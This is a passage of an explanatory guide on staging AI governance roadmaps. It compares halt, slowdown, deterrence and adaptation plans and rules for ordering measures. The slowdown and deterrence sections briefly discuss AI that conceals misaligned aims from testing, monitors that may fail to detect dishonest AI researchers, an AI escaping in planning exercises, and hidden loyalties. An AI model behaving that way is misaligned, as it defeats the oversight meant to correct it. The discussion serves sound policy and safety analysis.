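# How to Design a Staged Roadmap for Living with Advanced AI: Ordering Policy, Ethics and Technical Safeguards

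## What a staged roadmap is and what it has to cope with

A staged roadmap for advanced AI is a plan that sorts laws, institutions, ethical standards and technical safeguards into successive stages, each of which ends at a stated date or when a stated condition is met. Governments, AI companies and research groups have written such plans since at least 2017. They disagree about a great deal, including whether the most powerful systems should exist at all, but they all have to plan for AI systems that change within months, while a law or an inspection agency can take years to create.

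### The terms

"Advanced AI" has no settled definition. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists a dozen alternative terms, from "strong AI" to "highly capable foundation models". People generally use the phrase for today's most capable general-purpose systems and for the stronger ones that may follow. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed rules for it in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).

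One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Older writing pictured a single "seed" program that rewrites itself. The loop can also run through an ordinary company whose current models write the code and run the experiments for the next ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Planners like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023, OpenAI described the technical side of making superintelligence safe as an open research question.

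A timetable can fail if its milestones are loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, cites a survey that asked AI researchers about two similar milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. If a plan's second stage begins "when AI can do all human work", two readers could place its start 69 years apart even if they agree about the technology.

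The remaining terms are about planning. A stage is a period of the plan with its own set of measures. A milestone is an observable event or state that the planners name in advance, and a trigger is a milestone that obliges a named actor to take a named action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about slow progress if an AI system completes a several-week software project on its own. They call this event a trigger, but by the definition here it is only a milestone, because no named actor has to do anything. It would become a trigger if, say, a law required a safety regulator to start inspecting the developer within thirty days.

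A gate is a point that development may not pass until developers have shown that stated safeguards work. Unlike a missed trigger, which lets development continue, a gate stops development if nobody produces the evidence. Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it working. If an inspectorate takes two years to staff, the decision to create it has to come two years before inspectors are needed, when the need may still look doubtful.

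A list of principles is not a staged roadmap. In September 2021 a Chinese state committee published ethical norms for AI, with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. For example, people must be able to shut an AI system down at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the document contains no means of enforcement and no penalties. The requirements are also not ranked by priority, so a ministry could endorse all twenty-four without knowing which to put into effect first.

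Another limitation of forecasts is that they can give the odds of an event without showing what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments have made so little use of them. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell from that number alone whether a given policy would raise or lower it. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for forecast events the way defence planners prepare for contingencies, whether or not experts agree on the probability.

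A roadmap needs more than an order of steps. In OpenAI's 2023 proposal, companies would adopt safety rules voluntarily, individual countries would then impose them, and eventually something like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the largest projects. But the proposal included no dates and no event that would move the world from one step to the next.

### An early example: China's plan of 2017

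The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets out its objectives in three steps, each of which pairs technical and commercial goals with goals for law and ethics (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

| By | Technology | AI industry, core and related (RMB) | Law and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion; over 1 trillion | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
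| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion; over 5 trillion | First AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems; a capability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion; over 10 trillion | More comprehensive laws and regulations; an ethical norms and policy system |

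The last part of the plan assigns the work. A high-level committee on science and technology reform coordinates it, the Ministry of Science and Technology carries it out through a new implementation office, and an advisory committee assesses major decisions. Officials have to break the plan into tasks with responsible units and schedules, review progress every year and at intermediate points, and adjust the programme as they reach targets or the technology changes. Among the legal measures, the State Council asked for early work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots because those were already in use. In December 2017 the industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan for the first stage, which DigiChina's *Translation* notes included concrete metrics for measuring progress.

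The plan has most of the parts of a staged roadmap, with an end state, stages, responsible bodies and a procedure for revision, but it lacks triggers and gates. The State Council tied the steps to the calendar, and nothing in the three objectives makes the technology goals for 2025 wait for the ethics goals of 2020. The milestones also vary in precision. An auditor could check 400 billion RMB of industry output, but it is much harder to say when a country has achieved the "initial establishment" of AI laws.

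China met the 2020 legal and ethical target only on a lenient reading. An official expert group published governance principles in June 2019, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). But *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and Sheehan (2025), describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Chinese start-ups took 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The internet regulator's main AI rules came later, covering recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI in July 2023.

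It is less clear whether China met the 2025 target. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview in a legal directory, treats it as largely met, based on the rules just listed, a 2025 regulation on facial recognition and three broader statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. China added AI to the Cybersecurity Law only in October 2025, as Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to encouraging the use of AI in cyber defence.

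China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025 in favour of vaguer wording, as Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025) describes in detail. Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, reported in May 2026 that the cabinet was again planning comprehensive legislation. An official of the state planning commission promised on 3 November to speed it up. China had no national law devoted to AI at that date, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature's standing committee passed several laws three days later, listed in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), on matters such as cross-border corruption, water and the Antarctic.

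Ethics followed a similar course. In April 2026, a few months after the target year ended, ten government departments issued trial rules for the ethics review of AI (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). Unlike the 2021 norms, an earlier draft of these rules would require companies and universities that build AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire one (CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*).

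Whether this counts as late is debatable. In an interview excerpted as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend the sequence, in which sector rules come first, courts and pilot schemes supply experience, and a national law follows "once the necessary conditions are in place". That seems a sensible way to regulate something unfamiliar, but it can't be checked until someone lists the conditions. The 2017 wording is similarly vague, since "initial establishment" could describe a set of ministry rules about as well as a statute. That is how a legal directory can regard the target as largely met even though, in the target year, deputies to the national legislature were calling a national AI law highly necessary.

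### Conditions in December 2026

A staged roadmap has to cope with AI systems that keep arriving ahead of schedule. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports this measure for an OpenAI model on problems it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set, but even its lower end is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

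AI also speeds up AI research, though outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. In one small example, three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of the RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability. They suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems automate more than half of that research. The laboratories are best placed to measure that share, but they may be reluctant to do so alone because the results would interest both competitors and regulators.

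Legislation moves at very different speeds depending on who makes it. China's internet regulator took three months, from April to July 2023, to turn a draft on generative AI into final rules, which it softened after scholars and companies objected. The country's general AI law is unfinished nine years after the State Council set its targets. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, a law that took as long as China's would arrive well after AGI. The number of developers adds to the difficulty. China alone has more than 6,600 AI companies, according to an October Caixin headline. Far fewer companies build frontier models, and the best known of those, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, are American or Chinese. Singer and Sheehan date China's arrival at the frontier to DeepSeek's R1 model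 of early 2025. Since then, no single government has been able to set the pace for all developers.

### What the author of a roadmap has to settle

1. What is the end state? The State Council wanted world leadership by 2030. An author who wants superintelligence never to exist, or who accepts a handover (the transfer of final authority over some class of decisions from people to AI systems), will rank the same measures quite differently.
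2. In what order do the measures come? Urgency is one consideration and lead time is another, and they often point to different measures.
3. What triggers the next stage? A date is easy to check but blind to events. A capability is more relevant, and people will argue about whether a model has it.
4. Which institution acts, and with what powers? Where several countries are involved, this includes verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply.
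5. How do people revise the plan? Some revision is unavoidable when forecasts for 2028 fail within the year. But the draft AI law vanished from the State Council's list in 2025 through a change of wording, and scholars were left to debate whether the government had altered its method or its mind. A revision procedure should at least require whoever drops a target to say so and give the reason.

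## Choosing the end state: halt, slow down, deter or adapt

A roadmap starts with the end state because a measure that serves one end state can work against another. Building more chip factories is one such measure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want Western countries to secure their own production of AI chips, since a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could end the West's advantage in AI. But for someone who wants to halt AI development, more factories are a danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2040* warns that if factories kept expanding during a halt, the world would have far more computing power when the halt ended, and AI would then advance much faster than before. *Plan A*, a proposal for slowing AI down from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, allows more factories, provided that rival countries can destroy the new data centres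 if the deal fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their research and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public. Nobody can take back a published method, so a roadmap author who starts with open research and later changes the end state may be unable to return to secrecy.

Most published plans aim at one of four end states, and their supporters disagree mainly about whether superintelligence is close and how long rival governments could keep an agreement about it. People who want a halt think superintelligence may well be close and that an agreement could last for decades. Those who would slow down expect an agreement to last ten or twenty years, so they want to get something done in that time. Supporters of deterrence don't expect governments to keep any agreement without a threat of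 force. Those who would adapt doubt that superintelligence is coming in the form the others fear, so they see much less for governments to agree about.

### Halt

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan to prevent human extinction. In the Safety phase, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from building AI that people can't control. ControlAI wants these measures to be strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the Stability phase, countries set up international institutions so that the controls survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue projects. In the Flourishing phase, researchers develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design.

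ControlAI's plan leaves the science of controlling superintelligence until last, but would make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until that science exists. AI companies are doing the reverse, and the AI Futures Project accuses them of having convinced themselves that they can work out how to control superintelligence as they build it. ControlAI's end state still includes very powerful AI, as long as people stay in control of it.

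Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a narrower halt. He would close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, because such systems could replace people wholesale. He wants companies to keep building controllable systems, which he calls Tool AI. These include self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and very capable question-answering systems, which can be general but unable to act by themselves. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there, since biologists and physicists with good tools don't also need an artificial colleague.

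He would close the gates with four measures:

- Developers report the compute behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. At first they send in good-faith estimates every quarter, and later they supply cryptographic proof.
- Governments forbid anything above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Companies that build systems with all three properties face strict liability, under which they answer for any harm by default. They can escape it by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable.
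- A licensing agency requires the developers of the most capable systems to guarantee their safety before they build them.

Aguirre orders these partly by lead time. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal into effect, and he doubts there is that much time. He therefore wants legislators to start with liability, because courts already hold developers responsible for damage and could apply a stricter rule without detailed technical standards. Once the licensing rules exist, a company could avoid strict liability by following them.

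The caps are the least durable part of the scheme, as Aguirre admits. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, after five years a developer could match a model at the 10²⁷ FLOP cap using about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which reporting begins. A government would have to keep lowering the caps or replace them with limits on capability, which are much harder to define.

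The best-known call for a halt came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded. Its one-sentence statement of 22 October 2025 drew signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon and the Duke of Sussex, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is also "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page later showed 71,390 signatures.

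No one is assigned to judge whether the two conditions have been met. To put them into law, a legislator would have to decide which body measures the scientific consensus and whether "the public" means voters in one country or in every country. The vague wording probably helped attract such a mixed group of signatories, but it would also let a future government declare that it had met the conditions.

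Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt hopeless because armies want AI that can hack and operate by itself, the abilities a halt would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a fair criticism of a pledge, but ControlAI and Aguirre want laws. On secrecy, Aguirre argues that governments could check and enforce the limits through a handful of companies, since one firm makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips and one manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same bottleneck in their own plan to track every high-end chip, which makes it hard for them to rule out a verified halt.

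The objection that a halt can't last is harder to answer. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write Plan A, makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that treaties collapse. START and New START, the two main agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended in 2026 after a few decades, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also hide some of its chips. With 1.5 percent, an estimate Alexander cites, a secret project might need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also improve, and once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't find every project. He adds that delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

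Supporters of a halt have replies to some of this. The commenter under *AI 2040* suggests cutting chip production and banning research on more efficient chips, so that anyone who left the agreement would start with fewer, less efficient chips. The number of hidden chips might fall as they wear out or their owners sell them to buy-back schemes, and employees might reveal where the rest are. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and concluded that the best strategy was a halt backed by the ability to switch AI development off. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets their report as saying that this option depends on the fewest conditions.

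Alexander's precedents weaken the case for a halt less than he suggests. ControlAI asks for a 20-year halt, and the nuclear arms agreements lasted longer. But those agreements limited weapons both sides already had and understood. A halt would require governments to give up something they expect to be enormously valuable, and cheating would become cheaper every year.

### Slow down

Another group of planners accepts superintelligence as an end state but wants it later and under supervision. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the AI Futures Project's version as a delay until 2040. Broadly, the United States and China would agree to slow down, hold AI at about the level of top human experts for some years, and use that AI to work out how to align stronger systems.

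The long pause in the middle of the plan reflects a guess about how hard alignment is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains his reasoning in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on testing to reveal every failure. They may also have to stop and retrain systems from scratch several times. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people, a few years might be enough.

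Kokotajlo prefers slow progress to a halt partly because of secret projects. A hidden competitor would eventually overtake countries that had stopped completely, whereas countries that were still making progress could adjust their speed to stay ahead. He would not want them to go too fast either, since the hidden project would probably be stealing their results. This is mostly a judgement about politics, and he says he might support a complete shutdown if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

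Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to the part about AI researchers. In reactions collected by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people and AIs working together on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He suspects the right answer is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, which people who have spent years preparing to build it are unlikely to accept.

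Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. That protects people only if the supervisors can tell that it is unsolved, and they would be judging research done largely by the kind of AI whose honesty is in doubt. They could have one company's AI check the work of another's, or test the monitors with AIs that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. Neither method would help much if all the AIs made the same mistake. Even so, Soares doesn't think attempting the plan would be completely fatal, because the slowdown might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt development.

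### Deter

Hendrycks and colleagues start from rivalry between countries rather than from an agreement. A country that races to build superintelligence endangers itself and every other country if it loses control of the system, and can dominate the others if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a government that understands this should not start. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

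The rivals would have a range of methods, which the three authors arrange as a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies read the messages of AI developers and learn what is worth attacking.
2. Hackers or bribed and blackmailed insiders secretly corrupt training data or model weights, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Governments openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
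4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. Governments threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs will usually be enough. They also argue that a country can't protect itself. No current defence would save an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, though no government has announced it.

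Deterrence won't work on terrorists, who may not care about retaliation, so the strategy has two other parts. For nonproliferation, governments track high-end chips, and developers protect their model weights and refuse dangerous requests. For competitiveness, countries build their own chips and drones and extend their laws to cover AI agents. The three parts run side by side, so a government could begin them all at once.

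Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the stand-off to be the end state. They hope that growing wealth will improve relations between the powers, which could then build superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. They want the countries to accept only a very small risk, and cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who, before the first atomic test in 1945, set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. But they don't link the end of the stand-off to a particular event, and better relations have no definite start date for an official to check.

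The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Everyone recognises a nuclear launch, but a destabilising AI project can look like an ordinary data centre that serves customers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a country can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief may rest on poor intelligence. Secret sabotage makes the threshold even harder to learn. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives hackers good cover and avoids a diplomatic crisis. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate, so it has no new reason to hold back.

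Weak evidence suggests governments might not act in time. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs, mostly starting a few months before AI research is automated. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the players usually race, and that other countries are slow to see the danger. Leaders in the exercises often reverse course only after an incident such as an AI's escape, and usually too late. One wouldn't expect this if MAIM were already the default. But the group ran some of these exercises while writing its forecast of a race, so the starting assumptions may explain much of the result.

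Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of misunderstanding. They want governments to agree in advance on what each rung of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. AI systems could inspect the sites and report only whether a developer was building a forbidden model, which would protect commercial secrets. They also mention an off-switch that several countries would control together.

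With inspections and a shared off-switch, deterrence looks a lot like a negotiated slowdown. Hendrycks himself complained under *AI 2040* that the AI Futures Project had used a version of MAIM without crediting it. The remaining disagreement is largely about order. He and his co-authors think that the threat already exists and will push governments to negotiate, while the AI Futures Project would have governments negotiate first and build the means of destruction into the deal. Negotiating first carries less risk of an accidental war, but it is useless if governments refuse to talk.

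### Adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the other three groups are planning for the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and organisations needed time to put them to use. The 69-year gap between the survey forecasts in the RAND report shows how long AI researchers expect such a delay to be.

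Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning institutions' ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, along with ordinary regulation of AI's uses. To defend against hackers, for instance, they would strengthen the computer networks under attack before trying to keep capable models from spreading. They also think plans built for superintelligence could do harm. Letting only a few licensed companies run powerful AI, for example, would give those companies and their regulators a great deal of power, and everyone else would depend on them not to fail. A roadmap based on this view needs no final stage, because its designers would keep reviewing the rules as they learned how people used the technology.

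Other sceptics are blunter. In a reaction to Plan A collected by thezvi, the journalist Timothy B. Lee called the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He blamed an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who don't. Joshua Saxe asked why nobody had learned from the case of radiologists, whom AI was supposed to replace but didn't.

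People on the other side concede part of the argument about harm. Aguirre admits that, within a single country, his compute caps look a lot like nationalising computing power, but he still considers them safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a president with dictatorial ambitions could abuse the powers in Plan A. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that public research would expose hidden loyalties in AI systems and that slow progress would stop any one group from pulling far ahead. His answer works only if a sudden leap in capability is possible. Otherwise, governments would have taken on large new powers to prevent something that couldn't happen. thezvi, who does expect superintelligence soon, agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A.

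Resilience is limited because a society can't recover from every kind of shock. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an engineered pathogen copies itself and would spread faster than anyone could develop a vaccine. Power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years, and the transformers that a cyberattack could burn out may take years to replace. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to cope with most misuse of AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons. Someone who favours adaptation can rightly reply that a government should monitor disease and replace old software anyway, and all four groups could support this. But these measures also take a long time to put in place, so a government that relies on them would have to start early.

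New capabilities alone don't settle the dispute. GPT-6 Astra passed a level in 2026 that forecasters had expected by 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how quickly people put AI to use. The AI companies' own use of it is a better test. A hospital may take years to approve and install a new system, but a company that automates its own research is both developer and customer, so most of the usual delays disappear. Kokotajlo complains that the companies are automating their own jobs first, when they should automate them last. If this sharply accelerated progress, the comparison with electricity would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a much stronger case if AI did most of the research and progress stayed at about the same pace.

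### Five plans for the United States

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, and considers these five to be the main ways in which the United States could respond to superintelligence. Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours as choices that a president might face in 2028 or 2029:

- Plan A: make a deal with China and slow down together.
- Plan B: slow down a little, and sabotage Chinese AI to keep it from overtaking.
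- Plan C: "burn the lead", which means spending America's head start of a few months on modest safety rules and still finishing first.
- Plan D: do nothing to slow the race, and let companies and the armed forces put AI in charge of as much as they can.
- Plan S: shut it all down.

The lettered plans are sorted by what the United States does about China, so they only partly match the four end states. A halt, for which MIRI has drafted an international agreement, is Plan S, and a supervised slowdown is Plan A. Deterrence and Plan B both involve sabotage but have different aims. Under Plan B, the United States attacks Chinese projects to stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to remain vulnerable, and they oppose an American crash programme for superintelligence because they expect China to attack it.

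None of the five lettered plans covers adaptation. Plan D comes closest because the government does little, but people who see AI as a normal technology need not want a race or AI control of the armed forces. The omission follows from the group's forecast that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. An official who treats the five plans as the only options has therefore accepted that forecast, perhaps without noticing.

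The sorting is more useful for showing where the plans diverge. In the group's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify American compliance. An author who wants to keep Plans A and S available would therefore put the technology for mutual inspection in an early stage, before anyone has chosen between them.

The table lists each position's first step and the events that would count most strongly against that position. A planner can include those events in a roadmap as milestones for reconsidering the end state.

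| Position | What it does first | What would show it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Bans superintelligence in national law and limits computing power | Countries abandon or evade the ban within a few years, or training becomes too cheap to police |
| Slow down | Negotiates a US–China agreement with mutual inspection | Supervisors can't tell whether expert-level AIs are doing honest alignment research, or a complete halt proves easier to maintain |
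| Deter | Makes the threat of sabotage clear and tracks AI chips | A country comes close to superintelligence and no rival acts, or an act of sabotage leads to war |
| Adapt | Strengthens defences and regulates particular uses of AI | AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, or one AI-assisted attack does damage beyond recovery |

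## Deciding which measures come first

An author who has chosen an end state still has a long list of measures, and only so many officials, legislators and engineers to carry them out. Five rules help to put the list in order:

- Start early on whatever takes longest to build. Work on an inspectorate has to begin well before work on a reporting rule, even if both must be ready on the same day.
- Build what other measures depend on. A government can't enforce a cap on training compute until developers report how much they use, and countries need working methods of verification well before they rely on a treaty.
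- Act before the window closes. People have the most freedom to shape a technology when it first appears, as the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 passage that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes. After that, investment, equipment and habit fix the early choices in place.
- While evidence is thin, prefer measures that people can undo, and give priority to preventing harms that they can't. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but nobody can recall model weights that a developer has published. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to classify each use of AI partly by whether they could reverse its errors.
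- Favour measures that produce knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers because it would help safety research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also argued for starting with disclosure rules.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. The EU, South Korea and California have passed laws with transparency requirements, but these are too new for anyone to say in detail how they affect the risks. If the second stage of a roadmap depends on the results of those laws, the schedule should allow time to collect them.

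The rules can conflict. A government may have reason to start on a licensing agency now because it takes years to set up, but also reason to wait for better evidence because the agency will be hard to abolish once officials and companies have organised their work around it. Governments can often resolve this kind of conflict by splitting the measure. In this case, the government could train examiners and develop tests now, and decide later whether to require licences. If the danger never appears, it will have lost little more than the salaries it paid.

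None of the five rules accounts for how much good a measure does. A pointless treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would rank near the top, so the author should first remove any measure that doesn't serve the chosen end state.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology policy has long faced a conflict between acting early and waiting for evidence, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

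*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The two delays add up. Many of the risks of generative AI became apparent only after people were using it widely, and legislators then needed more time to respond.

A staged roadmap tries to deal with early uncertainty by splitting one decision into several. In the first stage, while people know little, the government adopts light measures that produce evidence. It also prepares heavier measures and announces what evidence would bring them into force. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers of this kind, with reviews every three or six months. Another approach is to study possible futures early. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars. People were debating how the cars should behave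 in unavoidable accidents while engineers were still testing them.

The same reasoning applies to ethical measures. Nobody can yet prove whether an AI system could be conscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) recommends that governments prepare for the question anyway, while AI designs and institutions are still easy to change.

Staging works only if stricter measures are still possible when the evidence arrives. If millions of people come to depend on companies' AI products during the first stage, the government may be unable to impose those measures even when it knows which ones are needed. So the first stage needs at least one measure that protects the government's ability to act later. For example, a legislature could give a regulator the power to block a model's release, even if no one expects the regulator to use that power yet.

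Collingridge's remedy, as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains, was for people to make decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. The data centres used to train frontier models fit this description fairly well, and so would a large international inspectorate. By Collingridge's standard, the measures that a roadmap's author has to start earliest are often the hardest to correct, which is another reason to build them in pieces.

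He also thought competition makes it harder to change course, because rivals work on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. This seems to describe the leading AI companies fairly well. Genus and Stirling mainly criticize him for never explaining how the people affected by a technology would gain influence over it.

Governments overcome the dilemma more often than one might expect. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. Countries allowed millions of polluting cars on the road and reduced their emissions later. Parson counts such cases as successes only where the environment can withstand the delay. With nuclear power, nobody could calculate the risks reliably, but a small number of expert operators ran the plants and engineers built in several layers of protection.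 He considers this a success even after Chernobyl, though he grants that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA while they assessed the dangers, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

Governments did worse when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, when the risk depended on how people would use a technology, or when one name covered many different things, as Parson says "artificial intelligence" does.

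Frontier AI looks like a mixture of these cases. People use it in as many ways as they use smartphones, but a few companies train it in enormous data centres, which makes training more like nuclear power. This suggests controlling training and the release of model weights in an early stage, and writing most rules for particular uses later, when there is more experience. The opportunity to control training may not last, because training keeps getting cheaper.

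For the hard cases, Parson advises adopting controls before anyone knows exactly what they should be, and making them easy to tighten, loosen or redirect. He admits that this would move some power from elected legislators to technical experts.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

Another reason to postpone a measure is that AI may soon be able to do the work. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think that AI capable of research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which they call an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask which of the resulting problems people have to prepare for now.

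They partly reject the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. The argument for that view is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other preparation would matter, while people could use an aligned one to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to superintelligence. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, scientists who search for drugs by hand now will affect only the period before that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology, because they expect the technology to come late. But leaving a problem to superintelligence can fail in two ways.

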